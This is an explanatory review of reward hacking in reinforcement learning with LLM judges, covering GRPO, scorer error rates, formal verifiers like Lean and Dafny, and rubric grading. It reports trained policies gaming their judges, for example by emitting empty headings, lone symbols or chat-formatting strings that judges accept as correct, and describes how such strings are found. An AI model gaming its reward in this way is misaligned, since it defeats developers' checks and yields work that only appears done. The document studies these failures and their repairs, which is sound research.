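# Reward hacking of language-model judges in reinforcement learning, and formal verifiers as a remedy

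## How outputs are scored in reinforcement learning, and how a scorer can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, the output is given a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, at first mainly for mathematics and programming and more recently for medicine, science and open-ended writing. The model being trained is called the policy. The reward has to come from a source that can score very many outputs cheaply. For tasks without a simple answer key, that source is often a second language model, called an LLM judge, whose verdict on each output serves as the reward.

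Language-model judges make mistakes, and a policy that trains against one for long enough can learn to produce outputs that score well but do the task badly or not at all. Researchers call this reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to replace the judge with a formal verifier, a program that accepts an output only if a proof shows that it meets a precisely stated requirement, called the specification. Two examples are Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. A formal verifier rules out many kinds of mistaken verdict, but it checks only what the specification states, so it can still accept a bad output if the specification is wrong.

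### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. The policy receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and randomly samples a group of outputs, so the attempts differ. A scorer gives each output a reward. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. When the scoring is automatic and usually binary (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

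The comparison step most often follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needs a second network that estimates how well an output ought to do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO does without this network, which saves memory, and measures an output only against its peers for the same prompt. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

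A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread. The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces the output, or suppresses it if the number is negative.

Suppose the policy makes sixteen attempts at a problem, the number DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If twelve are right, each right output has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. GRPO therefore gives more weight to each output of the rarer kind, whether right or wrong. If all sixteen outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

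In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an output (a word or piece of a word) has the same advantage, so a reward for a correct final answer also reinforces the steps before it, whether or not they are sound. Training can only amplify what the policy already produces at least occasionally. Rad and colleagues derive that if the policy's chance of producing a correct solution is zero, it stays zero. The same arithmetic applies to a trick that fools the scorer. Training can't reinforce the trick if the policy never produces it, but if the policy produces it once, on a problem where its attempts without the trick fail, that output receives a very large advantage.

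### Kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer by fixed rules. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy had to present its answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find and check it. Such checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected notation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the key has 1/3. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of scorer errors, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key, depending on the configuration.

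The usual scorer for code is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a function that should double a number might supply 1 and expect 2, but a function that adds one to its input would also pass. Nobody can test every input, so unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the test set 80-fold for HumanEval, a standard collection of programming problems, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

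Some LLM judges read a reference answer along with the prompt and the policy's output, then return a verdict or a score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one as a baseline. The judge compared each output with an answer from an expert or a stronger model and scored it from 1 to 10, and a program rescaled the score to between 0 and 1. Such a judge will probably recognise that 12/36 equals one third, but it can also accept wrong answers because of superficial cues, sometimes just a single stray token.

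Many tasks have no single right answer to compare with. For these, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria specific to the prompt. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the output meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. They set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a typical pitfall. For a hypothetical question about a child's fever, the criteria might be that the answer says when to see a doctor (essential), asks the child's age (important), mentions fluids (optional) and avoids recommending aspirin (pitfall). An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9, or about 0.66. The score can be wrong because the judge may misread the answer or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

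DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks using only rules and tests, because it had observed that neural reward models, networks that learn to output a score, are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general helpfulness, where no rule was available, it used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to hacking.

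### What Lean and Dafny check

A formal verifier differs from all of these in that it covers every case its specification describes. The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how. It asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every positive whole number n, or in other words that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the two numbers is always 1. In Lean the statement looks like this:

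```
theorem lowest_terms (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) :
    Nat.gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1
```

Subtracting the second number from the first leaves 7n + 1, and subtracting twice 7n + 1 from 14n + 3 leaves 1, so any common divisor of the two numbers must divide 1. Lean needs this argument as a complete formal proof, which a person or a language model has to supply. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Checking a few thousand values of n would not be enough, and neither would a persuasive explanation in English.

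*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) shows proofs of this theorem in both languages. The Lean proof, written by the AI system Seed-Prover, is about twenty lines long, while the Dafny proof is empty. Dafny has no explicit proof object. It turns the claim into a logical formula and passes that to an automatic solver, usually Z3. If the solver fails, the user adds hints, such as intermediate claims for it to prove first. A claim that fails to verify may therefore still be true, and a reward based on Dafny can reject a correct output because it lacked hints the solver needed.

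The main use of Dafny is to check programs against a contract. Bakšys and colleagues give one for a method that returns the larger of two integers. With the names changed, it reads:

```
method Larger(x: int, y: int) returns (z: int)
  ensures z >= x && z >= y
  ensures z == x || z == y
```

Each line beginning with "ensures" states a postcondition, something that must hold whenever the method finishes. A contract can also contain preconditions, which limit the inputs the method has to handle. Dafny works backwards through the code from the postconditions to find the weakest condition on the inputs that guarantees them. The solver then tries to prove that the preconditions imply this condition by showing that no counterexample exists. Code that compares x and y and returns the greater one passes, but code that always returns x fails because y may be larger.

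A formal verifier can catch an error that a unit test misses. *Setup & Installation*, a course page on Dafny, gives a doubling function whose contract requires the output to equal twice the input, and suggests replacing x + x with x + 1 in the code. Dafny should reject the change, but a unit test that checks only the input 1 would pass, because the altered program still returns 2.

All of this depends on the specification. If the second "ensures" line were removed from the contract above, a program that returns |x| + |y| would satisfy the rest, since that number is at least as large as either input. Dafny could then accept the program with a valid proof. According to the official Dafny guide, the tool proves that code matches its annotations, assuming that the annotations are correct. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about Lean, whose kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal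 statement but does not check whether the statement expresses the intended problem.

### Error rates and the size of the training signal

Comparing scorers requires a measure of how often they are wrong. Let t be the intended reward, the score that the designer would give with full knowledge: 1 for an output that deserves a reward and 0 for one that does not. Let r be the reward that the scorer actually gives. A false positive is a reward for a wrong output, and a false negative is a refusal of a right one. Their rates are

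FPR = probability that r = 1 when t = 0

FNR = probability that r = 0 when t = 1

and a single number, which statisticians know as Youden's index, combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect scorer has J = 1. A scorer that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones has a negative J. The designer decides what counts as t. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a correct answer, a correct answer that rests on faulty steps is a false positive.

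J matters because it measures how much of the training signal survives the scorer's errors, provided that these are purely random, meaning that the chance of an error depends on t and nothing else. A right output then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. One line covers both cases:

average of r = FPR + J × t

Now let s be the share of right outputs in the group. The group's mean reward is, on average, FPR + J × s. GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward, which leaves

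(FPR + J × t) − (FPR + J × s) = J × (t − s)

A perfect scorer would have given t − s, and the imperfect scorer gives the same signal shrunk by the factor J. The false positive rate no longer appears as a separate term because it raised every output's expected reward equally.

Gupta and Joshi cite Cai and colleagues' error rates for two scorers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. The LLM judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. If the errors were random, training against the judge would keep about half of the signal, and training against the checker would keep about nine tenths.

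*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the factor J is exact only when the training program subtracts the mean reward without also dividing by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does both, and the scorer's errors change the standard deviation too. Rad and colleagues derive that the average advantage of right outputs then exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards given. The last two columns below apply their formula to the MATH-500 rates and express this gap as a share of the gap under a perfect scorer.

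| Scorer | FPR | FNR | J | Signal left if half the outputs are right | Signal left if one in ten is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 90% | 94% |
| LLM judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 51% | 31% |

On hard problems the judge does much worse than its J suggests. If 100 of 1,000 outputs were right, it would accept about 84 of them and about 302 of the 900 wrong ones, so more than three quarters of the rewards would go to wrong outputs. Training would still move in the right direction on average, because a right output has an 84% chance of a reward and a wrong one only 34%, but the useful signal would be weak.

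Researchers disagree about whether random errors do lasting harm. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, the share of wrong outputs shrinks towards zero when J is positive, stays constant when J is zero and grows when J is negative. They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks while corrupting the rewards at chosen rates, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. They conclude that, as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the eventual outcome, and that a scorer with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as one that makes no errors.

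That seems too optimistic as a practical guide. In the same model, the share of wrong outputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps if there are no false negatives, but only in inverse proportion to the number of steps if there are some, so the last stretch of improvement can take far more than twice as many steps. Real training runs also have a limited number of steps, so slower learning can leave the model less accurate at the end. For the Python experiments at J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi list a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction directly on two small models and grade-school mathematics, using extra computation to generate more outputs per prompt, and the gap in accuracy persisted.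 The sign of J seems a fair guide to the direction of learning under random errors, but a developer with a fixed amount of computation will probably lose some accuracy if J is low.

### Errors that a policy can learn

The derivation of J assumed that errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on the prompt and on some feature of the output, such as its format, a keyword or its closeness to the right answer. The policy's behaviour does not affect how often random errors occur, so the error rates stay constant. When errors are systematic, the policy can learn to produce the feature more often or less often. The error rates then change during training, and a J measured beforehand no longer describes the scorer.

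Egashira and colleagues built known flaws into an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers, a task where a program can determine the right answer exactly. One flaw rejected correct answers written in a certain format. The policy stopped using that format and reached about the same accuracy as a policy trained with a clean checker. Another flaw accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Because almost every output then earned a reward, rewards within each group no longer differed. The advantages, which depend on those differences, disappeared, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a clean checker. Some other false positives made training collapse, in one case even though the false positive rate was very low at first.

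The two kinds of error therefore have very different effects on training. A systematic false positive draws the policy towards a feature that earns a reward without doing the task, whereas a systematic false negative drives it away from some feature, which may be harmless if the policy can still give right answers in other ways. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training only on a scorer's confident rejections, partly because false positives reinforce shortcuts. A false positive that the policy can learn to trigger is an exploitable error. The judge's 33.6% on MATH-500 does not show how many of its false positives are exploitable. They could be scattered over all kinds of output, or they could come from a few patterns that the judge accepts nearly every time, which would be much more dangerous.

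Reward hacking can now be defined more exactly as a rise in the reward given while the intended reward stalls or falls. Random false positives don't lead to it, because they inflate the average reward without teaching the policy any trick. The policy doesn't need anything like an intention to deceive, since GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note. Egashira and colleagues could plot both rewards in the arithmetic experiments because a perfect checker supplied the intended one. In ordinary training, a developer sees only the reward given, which rises in the same way whether the policy is getting better at the task or at exploiting the scorer's errors. The problem is older than RLVR. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how policies overoptimize learned reward models, so that the reward model's score keeps improving after true quality has stopped improving.

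A scorer can also fail by giving a spurious reward, which does not depend on the quality it is supposed to measure. The simplest example is a coin toss, which accepts half of the wrong outputs and rejects half of the right ones. This gives J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so by the derivation above the policy should learn nothing. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points. Researchers still disagree about why.

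## Comparing answers with a key: how LLM judges are exploited, and how they are repaired

Rule-based checkers need less compute than LLM judges and are much harder to fool, but they reject so many right answers that developers use LLM judges to compare answers with a reference instead. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections, had language models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label the answers, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its labels closely matched those of two people. They then ran three popular checkers on the answers of their strongest model. About 99% or more of the answers that the checkers accepted were right. Recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, ranged from 78% to 95% across checkers and collections. On a collection that covers physics,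 finance and other subjects, the three checkers' recall was only 35%, 47% and 58%. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4.

The problem gets worse as policies improve, because they solve harder questions, whose answers can take more forms. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct.

### A training run that ended in empty openers

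Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the best-known failure of such a judge by accident, while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions for *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy wrote four outputs for each question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is about ten times as large, compared each output with the reference answer and replied yes or no, and a yes earned the reward. They trained the policy using REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO, with normalized rewards.

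At some point the outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, surged at the same time, even though the training objective penalized it slightly. After the run, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases, its entire output was a short heading that introduced a thought process. Nearly all the other outputs were promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

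A policy would end up there because training reinforces outputs that earn more than the average reward. Such headings are a natural first line of a solution, so the policy probably produced one without a solution now and then. Suppose that the judge accepts a bare heading 90% of the time and that the policy's attempts to solve the problem succeed 50% of the time. While headings are rare, each one earns about 0.4 more than the average output, so training makes them more common. When nine outputs in ten are headings, the average reward is 0.86. An attempt to solve the problem now earns 0.36 less than average, so training makes such attempts less common.

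### How often judges accept a response with no content

Zhao and colleagues then tested how common the weakness was. They wrote ten responses with no content. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers such as a heading or the word for "solution" in another language. They paired each with every question in five benchmarks: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), the harder AIME contest, and two collections of general questions. They gave the judge the question, the reference answer and the response. Since no response contained an answer, every acceptance was a false positive.

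| Judge | False positive rate, average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to compare answers) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to compare answers) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

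The right-hand column seems more relevant to training, because a policy needs only one response that the judge wrongly accepts. The strongest general models had low rates on some datasets but not on others. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% of the empty responses on AIME and 0.9% on one of the general collections, but 17.6% on grade-school mathematics. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% on that general collection and 28.2% on AIME. These models are all old now. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that the newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost none of fourteen such strings, although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still accepted a single symbol on 84.7% of problems.

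A standard accuracy test would not have revealed any of this. Qwen2.5-72B judged 94.3% of the items in VerifyBench, a public test of answer-comparing judges, correctly, and Llama-3-70B 92.5%. Such tests consist of genuine attempts at a problem, so they don't measure how a judge handles a response that isn't an attempt.

Two simple defences don't work well. Blocking the known strings isn't enough, because Zhao and colleagues easily found more by searching 1.5 million sentences for ones similar in meaning to the English openers. GPT-4o accepted one of these rewordings on half of the GSM8K problems. Having the judge reason before it answers and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

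### Why a judge accepts an empty response

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves. They noticed that Claude 4, when told to compare the response with the reference answer, sometimes worked out its own solution and compared that with the reference instead. If the two matched, it output "yes" regardless of the response.

They offer two pieces of evidence. First, the false positive rate varied with the size of the Qwen2.5 model. It was lowest for the 0.5B model, which was nearly useless as a judge, and high at 1.5B to 3B. It fell at 7B to 14B and rose again at 32B and 72B, where models are good enough to solve many of the questions. Second, they deleted the question from the judge's prompt, so that there was nothing to solve. The average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0%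 on AIME.

The experiment shows convincingly that the question matters, but the explanation can't be quite right. A judge that relied on its own solution would accept an empty response only when it had solved the problem. Llama-3-8B accepted empty responses on 82% of AIME problems on average, and a model of that size can solve very few of them. The explanation also doesn't cover one of the general collections, where Qwen2.5-72B accepted 62.3% of empty responses with the question present and still accepted 50.1% after it was removed.

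A looser explanation fits more of the evidence. The judge may fill in the answer missing from the response, sometimes by working it out and sometimes by taking it from the reference. Huang and colleagues print the reasoning of a judge that was given a single opening bracket as the response and 0.3 as the reference answer. The judge described the response as a set whose only element was 0.3 and concluded that the two were equivalent. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) saw similar behavior in General-Verifier, which supplied its own answers for solutions that broke off before giving one, and then approved them.

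Deleting the question is therefore a useful precaution in mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it there. But they advise caution for general questions, where the judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers agree.

### A more accurate judge that training broke

Huang and colleagues trained a judge to make fewer mistakes and got a worse result, even though the judge's test scores improved. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. They tested the model before and after fine-tuning on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, the hard cases for which they wanted a judge. Fine-tuning raised recall from 49% to 62% and precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, from 68% to 73%.

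They then used each version in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of math problems. The rule-based checker scored every output first, and the judge scored only those it rejected. At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated the intended reward by using GPT-4o to grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions.

With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's estimate until about iteration 450, then jumped while GPT-4o's estimate fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long strings of random characters. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, hardly better than the 55.0% from training with the checker alone. The original judge was less accurate on the static test, but training with it led to 57.3% and showed no sign of hacking.

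The same thing happened with other training data. On a second mathematics collection, the rewards diverged at around step 400, and the best checkpoint reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% from training with the checker alone. On the mixed-subject collection, they diverged at around step 200. The final policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 36.4% for the untrained model and 41.4% for the model trained with the checker alone.

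Accuracy on ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how a judge will behave under training. It is less clear that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because the two versions also had different prompts. The fine-tuned judge saw the question and the original did not, and the experiment of Zhao and colleagues suggests that this alone could make a judge easier to fool. When Huang and colleagues tested both judges with thirteen kinds of meaningless or manipulative response on 471 problems, the original was also vulnerable, accepting 23.6% of the empty symbols compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. They suspect that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original. Lyu and colleagues trained a different policy against the same two judges and also found the fine-tuned judge easier to exploit. It was exploited in all three runs, and the original in one of three. They explain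 this result by counting both how often the policy produces each string and how often the judge accepts it.

### The same setup, with and without a collapse

Chance plays a large part in whether a policy finds a flaw in the judge. Li and colleagues ran the same training ten times, changing only the random seed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered only yes or no. Each run produced 8,000 outputs, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones.

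Five of the ten runs collapsed. When the researchers repeated the experiment on GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed, and the number of false positives per run ranged from 25 to 5,629. Across both sets of problems, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, which the policy had learned to produce. Most of the other false positives that the researchers describe imitated the hidden formatting that separates turns in a chat.

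The threshold for "collapsed" is fairly low, at 2.5% of a run's outputs, so the term covers some runs that were only mildly affected. But results vary between seeds, so a single clean run doesn't show that a judge is safe. If half of all runs collapse, three clean runs in a row would still happen one time in eight.

The size of the policy matters too. With Qwen2.5-7B in place of the tiny model, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold. The larger policy solved more of the problems correctly, so empty outputs had less of an advantage over genuine attempts. A 7B policy can still fail, however, as Zhao and colleagues' did when it collapsed into producing empty headings. Their policy started from a model without instruction training and was trained with a different judge and different questions, and any of these could account for the difference.

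### Retraining the judge on bad responses

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by training it on examples of the kinds of answers it had wrongly accepted. They started with 160,000 judgments from earlier work, labelled by Qwen2.5-72B. They then sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it as wrong. These first sentences usually restate the task and describe what the solution will do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples and called the resulting models Master-RM.

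The 7B version accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten test responses was in its training data. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%, compared with about 89% for Qwen2.5-7B before the fine-tuning. Most of the drop in average acceptance seems to come from ordinary training in comparing answers. Multi-sub RM (in the table above), which is the same base model trained on the 160,000 judgments alone, accepted 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the base model under a somewhat different prompt. Adding the truncated solutions removed most of the remaining false acceptances, including most of those for the single response that Multi-sub RM still accepted 11.5% of the time.

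Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed responses and did not use it as the reward in a training run. This is a serious gap, since their discovery began with a judge that looked fine until a policy trained against it. Li and colleagues later tested Master-RM on a large pool of short strings found by an automated search against other judges. On between 9% and 10% of MATH and GSM8K problems, Master-RM accepted at least one of these strings as correct when it was the whole response. It accepted none when the researchers attached the strings to an ordinary wrong solution.

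Li and colleagues tested their repair inside training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on 10,000 examples, half of which the model should accept. The other half included strings that had fooled it or related models, such strings embedded in plausible solutions, and realistic wrong answers. They then repeated the ten runs on each set of problems.

| Ten runs on MATH | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
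|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 | 0 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 |
| Share of accepted outputs that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Policy's true accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |

No run collapsed on GSM8K either. Across both problem sets, the judge accepted 74 empty outputs, down from 11,594. This is the strongest evidence for any repair of this type, because it comes from repeated runs with a matched comparison.

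In two of the ten MATH runs with the repaired judge, outputs still shrank to under 30 words, though without many false positives. The repair also only partly covers new strings. The repaired judge's error rate was 0.4% on strings held back from the original search, but when a fresh search produced 3,954 new ones, at least one of them fooled it on about 10% of problems. A policy trained for far more than 500 steps would in effect run its own search, and no experiment has yet tested the repaired judge under those conditions.

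The choice of training examples also matters. When Li and colleagues first applied the same procedure to Omni-Judge, a model built to grade competition mathematics, the error rate on held-back strings barely changed, going from 30.4% to 32.3%. A few kinds of string dominated the training examples, and the judge learned little about the rest. When the researchers sorted the strings into nine kinds and weighted each kind equally, the rate fell to 10.0%. They could not confirm this improvement in reinforcement learning, because their small policy never produced the strings that fool Omni-Judge, so training did not collapse even with the unrepaired judge.

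### Judges that only give a verdict

Huang and colleagues instead recommend a discriminative judge, which is trained to give a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Their example is *xVerify* (2025), a family of small models trained on many language models' responses to difficult objective questions. GPT-4o and human annotators labelled the responses over several rounds of checking. In the test with thirteen kinds of bad response, two xVerify models accepted 0.1% and 0.4% on average. General-Verifier, which reasons first, accepted 7.7%, and the fine-tuned judge that the policy had hacked accepted 18.8%.

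The researchers also used the 3B xVerify model in a training run, again behind a rule-based checker. The training reward and GPT-4o's estimate differed by at most 0.004 at the reported checkpoints. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest was still rising at step 550, when it reached 21.7%, slightly above the best result with any other judge they used on the DeepScaleR problems.

They argue that a bad response can steer a judge's written reasoning, so a judge that writes none is harder to attack. The bracket that became a set containing 0.3 illustrates this. But removing the reasoning isn't enough to make a judge robust. When Zhao and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to answer only yes or no, it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. The Qwen3-30B-A3B judge that collapsed in half of its runs also gave one-word verdicts. xVerify, Master-RM and Multi-sub RM were all trained extensively on labelled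 comparisons, which may explain their robustness better than the format of their verdicts does. No experiment has separated the two explanations by training one model with and without written reasoning on the same data.

The evidence from training is favourable but covers only seven runs, all in mathematics. One is the run by Huang and colleagues. In the other six, Lyu and colleagues used the 0.5B xVerify model as the only reward. They had first taught their small policy to produce strings that fool judges, but it did not exploit xVerify in any of the six runs. This resistance to hacking did not bring a large gain in learning. Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points over a standard rule-based checker, although xVerify is far more accurate.

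### Rules first, a model second

The arrangement that Huang and colleagues used throughout, in which the judge sees only what the checker rejects, is a way to recover false negatives at low cost. Its effect on the training signal follows from the error rates. Treat the checker as having no false positives, which is nearly true, and suppose that the judge errs at random and equally often on the outputs that reach it. A right answer is then lost only if both scorers refuse it, while a wrong answer gets through whenever the judge accepts it:

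FNR of the pair = FNR of the checker × FNR of the judge

FPR of the pair = FPR of the judge

At the MATH-500 rates given earlier, the checker rejects 10.4% of right answers, while the judge rejects 16.2% of right answers and accepts 33.6% of wrong ones. Together they would reject only 1.7% of right answers, but J would fall from 0.896 for the checker alone to 1 − 0.336 − 0.017 = 0.647. To improve on the checker alone, the judge would have to accept fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. On the mixed-subject collection, where one of the checkers had a recall of 47%, adding the same judge would raise J from 0.47 to about 0.58. A judge therefore helps far more where rules work badly, and in ordinary mathematics only a fairly strict judge can help.

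The training results agree with this. In mathematics, adding the original small judge to the checker raised the policy's average by 2.3 points, to 57.3%, and lengthened training by 25.7%. On the mixed-subject collection, adding General-Verifier gave a gain of 3.6 points. *TinyV* (2025) describes the same design with a 1.5B model built to catch false negatives, and reports better final performance and faster learning than the baseline scorers gave. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each step taking 6% longer, and note that nobody has reported how often this model accepts wrong answers.

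Running a rule-based checker before the judge does not protect against hacking, however. An empty heading or a lone symbol never matches the reference answer, so the checker rejects it and passes it to the judge. All the hacked runs that Huang and colleagues describe ran a checker first. The checker only limits the harm done when the judge rejects correct answers.

The results for General-Verifier show how hard it is to certify a judge for this role. Huang and colleagues placed it behind a checker on three collections and saw no hacking in any of them. Li and colleagues used it as the only scorer for their 0.5B policy, and all five runs collapsed, with about half of each run's 8,000 outputs wrong but accepted. The difference probably comes from the policy. A weak model often breaks off before it reaches an answer, and General-Verifier completes unfinished solutions itself and then approves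 them. The missing checker can't be the main reason, since it would have sent all of those wrong outputs on to the judge. A developer who reuses a judge that worked well for someone else would need to test it again on the new policy's outputs.

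## Grading open-ended work: rubrics, reasoning judges and drift

A medical question or a request for a short story can have many good answers. Formal verifiers rarely apply to such tasks because nobody can specify precisely what makes an answer good. Developers often have an LLM judge score the answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version in which unwanted features have negative weights. An answer earns the weight of every wanted feature it contains and the size of the weight of every unwanted feature it avoids, and the reward is its total as a share of the maximum. A small rubric for the question "Why is the sky blue?" might look like this:

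| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that air scatters blue light more strongly than red light | 5 |
| Explains why the sky is not violet, citing both the spectrum of sunlight and the sensitivity of the eye | 3 |
| Says that sunsets look red because the light has crossed more air | 2 |
| Claims that the sky reflects the colour of the sea | −2 |

Suppose an answer explains scattering and sunsets, doesn't mention the sea, and says that the sky isn't violet because our eyes are less sensitive to violet. It gives only one of the two reasons the violet criterion requires, so it should earn (5 + 2 + 2) / 12 = 0.75.

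This reward can be wrong because of a judging error or a gap in the rubric. If the judge overlooks the word "both", it marks the violet criterion as met and the reward rises to 1. If the answer adds the false claim that the Moon has a blue sky too, even a perfect judge would still give 0.75, because no criterion covers that claim.

### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues measured judging errors by training a policy against one judge and grading its answers with three stronger ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, and separately on 19,806 science prompts. As the training judge, they used either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and they did not use its scores in training. On the policy's answers before training,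 GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

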